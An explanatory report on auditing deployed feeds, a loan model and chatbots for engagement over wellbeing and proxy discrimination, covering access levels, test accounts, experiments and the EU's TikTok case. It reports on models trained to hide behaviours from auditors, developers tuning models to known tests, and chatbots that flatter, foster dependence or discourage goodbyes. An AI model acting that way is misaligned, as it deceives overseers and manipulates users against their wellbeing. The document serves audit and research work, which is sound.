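# Auditing deployed models for engagement over wellbeing and for proxy discrimination while protecting trade secrets

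## What the audit must establish and what access it needs

In an algorithm audit, someone independent of an automated system's owner systematically examines the system against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Regulators, journalists, academics and hired firms audit systems ranging from social media feeds to hiring software. Owners usually want to keep the model, its data and its commercial aims secret, and the law often backs them. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what an auditor would like to read fits that definition.

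An audit may have to test different kinds of suspicion. For example, parents may believe that a video app, which picks the next clip for each user, keeps teenagers watching by playing them one distressing clip after another. A residents' group may believe that a bank's loan-scoring model gives an ethnic minority lower scores because of their postcodes, although its data never included ethnicity.

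The bank is hypothetical, but the feed closely resembles a real one. In November 2026 the European Commission objected, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, that the more a user interacts with videos on subjects such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. TikTok can still contest the finding. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor the app's rules, because the alleged harm lies in the repetition.

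The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on the duties of online services. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million active users in the EU. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* that these companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including risks to mental health, and undergo an independent audit every year.

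Both suspicions concern the deployed model that real users or applicants encounter, including its interface, filters and later updates. Because of these updates, an audit needs to specify its date and the version it examined. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

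For the feed, the auditor has to distinguish engagement from wellbeing. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, replies, watch time, session length and return visits. Wellbeing is how people fare, by their own considered judgement or by validated measures of health and life satisfaction. A model optimises for engagement over wellbeing when it chooses outputs that raise engagement although another available output would leave the user better off. This definition depends on which outputs were available, so a feed that plays dull clips because it has no others does not meet it.

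For the loan model, a protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, for which the law restricts differential treatment. A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. Proxy discrimination is worse treatment of a protected group caused by the model's use of a proxy.

### Objective, behaviour and effect

Each suspicion mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first is about the objective, meaning what the developers trained the model to maximise, such as predicted watch time. The second is about the deployed model's behaviour, such as showing more sad clips to an account that lingers on them. The third is about the effect on people, such as teenagers ending up unhappier with this feed than they would have been with a different one.

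An auditor who knows a model's objective still needs to measure its behaviour. Around 2017, Facebook counted emoji "reactions" five times as heavily as "likes" when it ranked posts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses this case to show what an early look at the objective might have achieved. An auditor who saw that ratio at the time would have had good reason to ask questions, but could not have told from it what kinds of posts would fill the feed. The company's own data scientists later found by measurement that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Cen and Alur also point out that one training procedure can produce many different models, depending on the data and the initial weights (the model's adjustable numbers).

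Behaviour also does not prove the objective. A feed that plays sad clips to a sad teenager might be designed to maximise watch time, to maximise users' ratings in satisfaction surveys, or simply to match new clips to old ones. Any of these designs could produce the same stream. This matters when the auditor's client wants to assign blame, because intent is relevant in much of US law.

The hardest step is getting from how the feed behaves to how it affects users. Unhappy teenagers may seek out unhappy videos, so a correlation between unhappiness and those videos does not show that the feed made anyone worse. The auditor needs a comparison group of similar teenagers with a different feed, and sometimes the company already has one. Martin relays a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, according to which the company kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive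 some design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random and recorded how its members fared, comparing them with other users would give better evidence of effect than any number of test accounts.

TikTok's own risk report shows how a company can cite evidence that doesn't measure whether its safeguards work. The company's main safeguard, "dispersion", breaks up runs of similar videos that are each permitted. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the company's "Medium" rating for the remaining risk drew on removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removal counts don't show how many similar permitted videos in a row a teenager still receives. For the tools that users operate themselves, the company counted how many people had adopted them,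 which doesn't show what the feed then showed them or how they fared.

The loan model's objective, predicting who will default, is probably blameless, but the model may still approve minority applicants at a lower rate. The effect of a refusal depends on what the applicant does next. Some will borrow at a worse rate, and others will avoid a debt they could not have repaid. A discrimination complaint usually concerns the decisions themselves, so the bank's auditor often needs to examine only the model's behaviour, whereas an auditor asked about teenagers' wellbeing must also examine the model's effects.

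Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs does not remove its influence. Suppose a town has two postcodes with 1,000 loan applicants each, including 800 minority applicants in the north and 100 in the south. A model that never sees ethnicity approves 50% of northern applicants and 80% of southern ones, treating everyone within a postcode alike. It approves 480 of the 900 minority applicants (53%) and 820 of the 1,100 others (75%). This can happen without anyone intending it. If past repayment differed between the groups, a learning algorithm lowers its error by using any input that helps to tell them apart. If the bank removes postcode too, some combination of employer, shopping habits and time at the present address may do nearly as well. The gap alone does not prove proxy discrimination, because postcode may also carry genuine information about repayment. The auditor cannot calculate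 the two approval rates without applicants' ethnicity, which the bank left out of the model.

An auditor should fix the claim to be tested before negotiating access. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the bank complies with the law, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The auditor also sets in advance how often the test may raise a false alarm. These choices make the amount of evidence the test needs, and therefore the amount of access, a statistical question rather than a matter of bargaining.

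### Three kinds of access

The usual vocabulary for access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper, Kolt and colleagues took "black box" and "white box" from security and software testing and added "outside the box".

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. This supports claims about the system's behaviour. For example, the auditor can open accounts that linger on sad clips and record what comes next, or submit two loan applications that differ only in postcode. These tests run on the deployed system, can cover situations that have not yet arisen, and still work if the architecture changes. They reveal little about the owner's trade secrets, although someone with enough queries can build an imitation of a scoring rule. Outputs do not reveal the system's objective or how users felt afterwards.

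White-box access adds the ability to run analyses on the model's weights and internal computations. The claim that it supports is still mainly one about behaviour, but it extends to behaviour that the auditor never happened to trigger. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to the views of its users. By querying, an auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering in them. But if no classifier can work out from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has much better grounds to expect that the model will not pander to either. A loan auditor could look for ethnicity inside the bank's model in the same way. (Finding it there would prove less than not finding it, since a model can carry information that it never uses.)

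The trade secret at risk is the model itself, because anyone who copies the weights can run the product. Casper and colleagues therefore describe a "de facto" white-box arrangement, in which auditors run whatever analyses they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Some intermediate results could still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues also suggest a process for ruling on owners' objections to particular requests. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are technical methods with the same aim.

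Outside-the-box access covers documents, data, code, logs and internal experiments about the model. Auditors can find the model's objective in the training code and ranking formula, and much of the best evidence of its effects in experiments the company ran on its own users. Owners have more reason to resist this kind of access than any other. Cen and Alur judge the training procedure to be arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and logs contain personal data.

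Auditors need good-quality records as well as access to them. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one that predicts reoffending and one that predicts healthcare coverage. The audits estimated the gap in outcomes between groups, about the simplest task in the field, using three kinds of data: aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Common ways of trimming or anonymising individual records strongly increased the error rates. A bank that trims or anonymises its applicant records to protect privacy may therefore make a gap between groups harder to measure. Zaccour and colleagues also see a risk that organisations will hand over low-quality data and take credit for cooperating.

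### Whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues drew up their classification to argue that outside auditors were getting too little access. As far as the public knew in early 2024, developers of the leading AI systems had let auditors query a model and read some summary documentation. Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries because a modern system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors guess which ones matter and miss rare failures. Auditors also cannot tell from outputs alone whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Methods that explain a decision from the outside are often misleading, and a failed test gives little guidance on how to fix the problem.

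Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially and blogs as mathbabe, answered these points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). In her view, an audit determines whether something is going wrong, and whoever repairs the system should find out why. She thinks an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. If a model consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not mind how it reaches its decisions. She uses all the historical data she can get instead of guessing at inputs, so she sees how the system treated actual people.

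That last reply is a larger concession than it appears. Her data come from the companies, either voluntarily or because a regulator insists. A file of past applicants and decisions is outside-the-box material even if nobody looks inside the model, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of how much querying can reveal. They trained 56 language models to hide one of 14 behaviours each, including flattery and emotional bonding, and had an AI agent try to identify the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and it reliably caught flattery and emotional bonding, which show up in everyday answers. When a helper model wrote many varied fragments of text for the target to continue, success rose to 58.0%. No tool that read or altered the model's internals did as well, and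 one that pushed the model's computations towards "honesty" cut success to 22.3%.

This is less reassuring than it looks for someone auditing a deployed chatbot, because the best black-box tools let the agent write the start of the model's reply or feed it raw text without the chat format, and a consumer chat window normally allows neither. The gains also largely disappeared on the models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and then went through the stronger training against confession. The benchmark does show that the value of access to a model's internals is limited by the auditor's skill in using it.

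The TikTok case supports the same conclusion. Martin reports that an official told reporters the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". But the investigators had also obtained the company's internal documents and data, and had analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The case therefore suggests that an auditor can do without the weights, but it doesn't show that outputs alone are enough. Outsiders did learn something from outputs. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, notes that Amnesty International had earlier documented in two studies how the feed can draw children who engage with mental-health videos towards depressive content. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which partly addresses the concern about developers who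 know the tests.

O'Neil seems right about the loan model and wrong about the feed. A bank has a limited set of inputs and a record of every past decision, and the complaint is about those decisions. The complaint against the feed includes claims about what the company was maximising and what happened to teenagers, and neither can be established from outputs alone. Cen and Alur take a position between the two camps. They argue that auditors should always have black-box access, will often need more, and can often do without access to the whole development pipeline.

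Later work has mostly built on the 2024 classification. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) keeps its levels, including de facto white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reduces them to three and matches these to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The meanings of the labels have also changed. In the 2024 classification, "grey-box" meant a partial view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to cover logs and system prompts, much of which would have counted as outside-the-box material in 2024. Readers of an audit report should therefore look for a list of what the auditor had access to.

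In practice, auditors often get little of this access. Brundage, Casper and colleagues want auditors to have staff interviews and board minutes as well as model internals. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, place the best current practice on the lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Developers who grant deeper access mostly do so by private contract, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that growing secrecy makes black-box methods more attractive. This reflects limits on what auditors can get and doesn't affect which claims those methods can support.

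For the two cases, the least access that would do is roughly as follows.

| Audit question | Minimum access | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feed keep playing distressing clips to an account that lingers on them? | Black-box | Very little |
| Does a change of postcode alone change the loan decision? | Black-box | Part of the scoring rule |
| Does the bank approve minority applicants less often? | Outside-the-box: past decisions, with each applicant's group | Customer data and approval rates |
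| Can an analyst recover ethnicity from the loan model's internal computations? | White-box, or de facto white-box | The model's weights |
| What did the developers train the feed to maximise? | Outside-the-box: training code and ranking formula | The training procedure |
| Does the feed leave teenagers worse off? | Outside-the-box: internal experiments with wellbeing measures; failing that, an independent study with volunteers | Experiment results, product plans and user data |

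## Testing a recommendation feed for engagement at the expense of wellbeing

A recommendation feed is a ranked list of posts that the platform rebuilds whenever a user opens or refreshes the app. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, watch it to the end and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the highest-scoring posts first:

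score = (weight of action 1 × its probability) + (weight of action 2 × its probability) + …

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) combined ten predictions of how a user would respond to a tweet, including whether they would linger on it for at least two minutes. Social media platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising (ProMarket, 2025), so they have a commercial reason to favour whatever keeps people on the app.

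A hypothetical feed gives a reply a weight of 10 and a like a weight of 1. Post A has a 10% chance of drawing a reply from a user and a 5% chance of drawing a like, so it scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.05. Post B has a 1% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like, so it scores 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.30. The feed therefore ranks A well above B. But when the platform surveys its users, most might say they would rather see B, perhaps because A is a provocation that people reply to out of annoyance.

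Even if the model's predictions in this example are perfectly accurate, the weights put A ahead of B. B would overtake A only if the weight on replies fell below about 1.7. The platform could also put B first by adding a prediction of what users would say in the survey. If 20% of users say they want posts like A and 70% want posts like B, any weight above 1.5 on that prediction would be enough. A tenfold weight on replies is modest for a real platform. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

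An auditor who has the ranking formula can read its weights. One who can run the model can use SHAP, which divides a single output among the model's inputs, to see what moved a post up. Auditors with neither kind of access have to work from the posts that appear in the feed.

### Test accounts

An automated test account, or "sock puppet", is a fake user operated by a script. The auditor sets up two new accounts with the same age, location and device. One lingers on sad clips and the other on football, and the auditor logs what the feed serves each of them next. Feeds vary from day to day, so one pair of accounts proves little, but a difference that recurs across many pairs must come from what the accounts did. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 such experiments. They started accounts on Democratic or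 Republican videos in three US states and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. The partisan content that followed differed systematically and asymmetrically between the two sides.

This design can show how a feed responds to a given behaviour, but not how many real users behave that way. For example, studies with test accounts found that watching conspiracy videos on YouTube led it to recommend more of them, but later work with people's actual browsing records found that the recommender was not the main driver of attention to extreme videos. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) review this history in *Auditing the audits* and note that the accounts in one large study followed YouTube's recommendations blindly, unlike real viewers.

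Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured how much an auditor's design choices can change the result. They trained a model on tweets that volunteers had seen, liked and retweeted, and used it to simulate the timelines of 6,363 real Twitter accounts over 15 days. Each account had one timeline ranked by predicted likes and retweets and another with the newest tweets first. Because they had both timelines for every account, they could calculate what an auditor using unrealistic test accounts would have reported.

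The measured difference in tweet age between the two timelines depended heavily on how many accounts a test account followed. For test accounts following between 10 and 100 others, the typical tweet was 4.8 hours old in the engagement timeline and 2.8 hours old in the chronological one, a gap of two hours. For those following a realistic number, it was 4.5 hours old in the engagement timeline and 47 minutes old in the chronological one, a gap of 3.7 hours. An auditor whose test accounts followed too few others would therefore have found only about half the real gap. One passage of the paper warns that such accounts may overstate the difference between timelines, while another says they may understate it. The figures support the second. Three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, but the test accounts in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60.

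Short sessions bias the result in the other direction. The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets. An auditor who read only the first ten would have found that engagement ranking cut the variety of authors by 40%, compared with 30% for sessions of realistic length.

The simulation treats sessions as independent, but in a rabbit hole, what a user does in one session changes the feed in the next. Auditors should take from the paper that account design matters, but should not assume that its percentages apply to a test for rabbit holes.

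### Donated data

Auditors can find out what feeds show real people by asking users to donate their data, typically through a browser extension that records each post on their screen. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) used such an extension to compare volunteers' timelines with the accounts they followed. They found that Twitter's ranking favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets, as well as friends from the user's own community.

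Volunteers select themselves, which can bias the sample. A teenager who spends the night watching videos about self-loathing may be among the least likely to install a researcher's software. A browser extension misses anything people watch in a phone app, which could be nearly everything for a short-video feed. Recording a whole feed is also intrusive and expensive.

Even a perfect sample would not separate the platform's contribution from the user's, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. The auditor also needs to know what the same person would have seen in a different feed.

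### Comparison with another feed

Milli and colleagues made that comparison in an audit of Twitter in February 2023. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses, recording them in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. For each of 806 US users, a browser extension captured the first ten tweets in the engagement-based timeline, covering the screen so that the user did not see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

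The table gives the main differences between the two timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies from tweet to tweet. A difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium by the usual rule of thumb.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
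| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking made readers feel more of every emotion measured, including happiness, and overall they wanted its tweets very slightly more than the most recent ones. The researchers had predicted that the ranking would make readers happier and calmer, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that found no support. Political tweets gave the clearest evidence of a conflict between engagement and users' own judgement. The political tweets the ranking picked were angrier than the most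 recent ones, and users wanted them less.

The team then tried a third ranking in an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. They kept the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that user had rated. This preference-based timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce the views people already hold. Milli and colleagues caution that the pool of twenty tweets was tiny, that half of it was picked for engagement, and that it may have contained few civil posts from the other side. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the extra exposure to content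 the reader agreed with.

A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline for comparison. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that it rewards accounts that post constantly. The algorithm may also have recommended some of the accounts that a user now follows. On TikTok, almost everything in the main feed comes from the recommender, so a feed of the latest videos from followed accounts would be a different product. A better baseline there would be a preference-based ranking of the same candidate videos, which only the company knows, because optimising for engagement over wellbeing means passing over a better output that was available.

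### Randomised experiments

None of these designs can show how a feed affects people over weeks or months. That requires randomly assigning users to different feeds. Platforms routinely do this by changing a setting for some users and comparing them with the rest. Twitter's internal tests showed that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform than chronological ranking did. In 2023, academics working with Meta reported that moving users of its apps to a chronological feed substantially reduced how much they used them. The change had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

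A randomised experiment can establish a causal effect only on outcomes that someone recorded, and companies mostly record engagement. It can also miss effects that work through other people. If one user in a hundred gets a calmer feed, the people who write the posts still have an incentive to provoke the other ninety-nine. The company also decides which experiments to disclose, so an auditor should ask for a full list of experiments before asking for results. The list should include experiments such as the one that left about 10% of TikTok's users without some of the platform's protections.

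Outside researchers have recently found ways to run such experiments without the company. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. A team under William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The diversified feed ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised political content and moral outrage by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The participants were all active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats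 or Republicans, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the figures may not apply to other platforms.

On a closed platform, a browser extension can rearrange the feed before the user sees it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on Facebook, X and Reddit, comparing five alternative rankings with a control group twice the size of each of the other groups. It is hard to keep people in such a study. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it the following January. Losing this many people makes the results less precise, and it biases them if people leave one version of the feed more readily than another. An auditor should therefore compare drop-out between the groups before looking at any other outcome.

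Milli and colleagues also mention an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved posts hostile to the other party further down users' Twitter feeds. Users liked and shared posts as much as before. This suggests that the trade-off between engagement and users' own preferences may be milder than critics and companies tend to assume, which makes it harder for a company to argue to an auditor that no better feed was available.

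### Whether engagement shows what users want

A platform can reply that people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists have long given more weight to these revealed preferences than to survey answers, because the answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. If someone says in a survey that they want documentaries but then spends a contented evening watching dance videos, an auditor who relied on the survey would be judging the feed by that person's self-image.

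The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it treats all engagement as the same kind of evidence. Epstein and colleagues asked 715 US users of X in late 2024 about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts that X could have shown them. Users' values matched those in posts from accounts they had chosen to follow fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but did not match the values that X's ranking promoted, where the correlation was −0.15.

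Likes and reposts tracked people's stated values, but replies barely did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People apparently reply to things they object to. A ranking that weights replies heavily would serve more objectionable posts, which would draw more replies. Epstein and colleagues say this loop is a possible explanation but still needs a causal test. Their data on individual behaviour are limited to 961 engagement events from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those events were replies. In a second preregistered study, they found the mismatch again for Democrats but a slight match for Republicans.

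The companies' own experience also counts against treating short-term engagement as a simple measure of what users want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve user retention. Returning to a platform is also behaviour, so if a feed that gives more weight to surveys retains more users, then short-term clicks and replies were a poor guide even to revealed preference.

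Surveys about single posts also have limits, as the preference-based timeline showed. The survey answer "I want to see posts like this" is closer to a user's considered judgement than replying to the post is, but it does not measure health or life satisfaction. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos. A sensible auditor would survey users about the same posts they engaged with, find out which actions agree with their answers, and then ask the company how heavily it weights the actions that don't.

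### From exposure to harm

Suppose an auditor's test accounts show that lingering on body-image videos triples the number of them in the feed. This establishes exposure but not harm. Real teenagers may scroll past the videos faster than the test accounts did, or watch them without any lasting effect. They might also have looked for such videos elsewhere if the feed hadn't supplied them, and some of the videos may help, such as those that describe recovery.

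A feed can also greatly change what users see without changing the users much. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed made users see their network as more hostile to the other party, but it made no significant difference to what they posted, liked or shared. Milli and colleagues found a small rise in sadness, but it was a reaction to individual tweets and may have faded within minutes.

A null result for the average user does not show that a feed is safe. Suppose a feed lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation in 3% of its users and does not affect the rest. The average falls by 0.015 standard deviations. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If everyone in the experiment came from the vulnerable 3%, about 63 people in each group would be enough. It would be wrong to assign these people to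 a feed the auditor suspects of hurting them, but the auditor can ethically give half of them a safer feed than they have now.

Averages across all users can mislead an auditor. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared engagement ranking with chronological ranking for simulated users, and found that engagement ranking mostly favored views each political group already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from communist members of the French parliament. Averaged across all users, the results looked like a bias to the right, because tweets by far-right members appeared 70% more often. An auditor of a teenager's feed should decide in advance which groups to examine separately.

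### The TikTok case

The European Commission's case against TikTok shows that what an audit should measure depends on the complaint. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found fault with what it calls TikTok's addictive design, which according to Isola includes infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. An audit of that complaint would look at time, for example whether people stop sooner when autoplay is off and whether they are glad to have stopped. The Commission's finding of 6 November instead concerns the repetition of similar videos, and is directed at both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its safeguards.

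TikTok rejects the November finding. A spokesperson told The Record, a news site, that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes this reply and reports TikTok's claim that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Both findings are preliminary. TikTok can inspect the November file and answer in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

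The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made a particular teenager ill. For that legal question, exposure can be the right measure, provided it is exposure to whatever creates the risk. TikTok does not meet this condition in its risk report for 2025, where it cites removals of prohibited videos. In the same report, it accepts that "Concentrated Content", its name for repeated videos on one theme, can harm wellbeing even when each video obeys the rules.

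The report has other gaps that an auditor would want to close. Isola notes that TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers extended use and dangerous challenges. TikTok lowered the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium" because of its safeguards. It did not disclose how much repetition its dispersion system allows, and wrote only that it adjusts its tolerance according to the latest information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the system is working as intended.

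Three invented feeds, each with 100 videos for the same user, show what different measures would detect. Feed X has 20 body-image videos in a row. Feed Y has the same 20 spread out, one in every five videos. Feed Z has only four, far apart. None of the videos breaks any rule.

| Measure | Feed X | Feed Y | Feed Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed for breaking rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the user see at least one? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
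| Longest unbroken run | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the feed | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Removals and simple reach do not distinguish the feeds. Y looks as safe as Z when measured by longest run, and a dispersion system could easily turn X into Y. The Commission's complaint that TikTok's diversification measures "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended" would still apply to Y. An auditor should report both the longest run and the share, over a week or more, and preferably for the most exposed users as well as the typical one. Reach can fall while total exposure rises. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, engagement ranking reduced the number of far-left users who saw any tweet from one far-left party's politicians by 10% but increased the total number of times such tweets appeared by 34%.

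Auditors should test user controls separately. The Commission says that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's request. Martin adds that, according to the Commission, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the button stops working after a while. An auditor can test this with two matched test accounts, pressing the button on only one and then counting videos like the rejected one in both feeds each day for two weeks. The Commission also wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal, which would change the weights in the scoring formula.

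### What the Digital Fairness Act would require

On 11 November 2026, five days after the TikTok finding, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed by the Commission in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to Martin, the KIDS Act would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals.

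The Digital Fairness Act would require an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*; Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). Shortly before publication, Isola expected the duty to cover features that can encourage excessive or compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and to require accessible, effective controls.

Other provisions may apply more broadly. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Together, the two articles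 could cover designs that keep people scrolling even if they never buy anything, though a court might read them more narrowly. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, but the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that has pushed for stronger rules. The TikTok case lends her objection some support because the "not interested" button also leaves the work to users and, in the Commission's view, does not work well enough.

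An auditor could check from outside the company that a feature such as autoplay has an off switch, that the switch stops the feature, and that it stays off after an update. It is harder to find out whether the switch makes anyone better off, because people who choose to turn off autoplay differ from people who leave it on. To measure the effect, the company could show the switch prominently to a random half of its users and compare the wellbeing of everyone in the two halves, whether or not they used it.

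## Testing a chatbot with evaluation sets that hold up

It can be hard for an auditor to show that a feed had a better post available, because a feed picks from posts that other people wrote. This is easier with a chatbot, which writes every reply itself and could nearly always have written something better. For example, if a user says goodnight and the chatbot answers with a cliffhanger, it could have just said goodnight.

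Auditors test chatbots with evaluation sets, which combine test messages or situations with a rule for scoring the replies. Because human scoring is slow and expensive, most published sets use another language model, called the judge, to score the replies. A badly built set still produces precise-looking percentages, so auditors need to know how the set's makers chose the messages and checked the judge.

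### Signs of engagement-seeking

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a design code for chatbots that works well as a starting list of signs. They consulted more than 30 psychologists, safety staff at AI companies, and attorneys involved in lawsuits over chatbot harms. The table gives five signs with invented replies. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, which the scoring rule must allow for.

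| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging goodbyes | "Already? I was about to tell you something." | The user is in danger and should stay in contact |
| Encouraging dependence | "Bring every decision to me first." | The user asked for daily coaching |
| Flattery | "That's the most insightful question I've ever had." | The user wanted an opinion and the work is good |
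| Needless follow-ups | "Shall I write a sequel too?" | The original request was ambiguous |
| Posing as a substitute for people | "I understand you better than your friends do." | The user asked for role play |

Under the design code, each requirement is a default that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role play. An auditor therefore has to read the user's request before scoring a reply. Follow-up questions are the hardest to judge, because a good tutor or doctor asks many of them. Such questions are suspect when the user already has what they came for.

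### How training could produce these signs

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that companies should offer a chatbot mode optimised for long-term wellbeing, explains how the usual training method could lead to flattery. Raters choose between two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. A rater who reads an account of a quarrel with a friend may well prefer the reply that takes the writer's side. Nobody asks the writer a month later whether that reply helped to mend the friendship, so the delayed result is never used in training.

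Pressure to retain users can work in a similar way. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a chatbot on its users and keeps the one that brings the most people back the next day. If that version ends every reply with a question, the company has selected for needless follow-ups, possibly without any employee asking for them. Anderson and colleagues say that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less of it.

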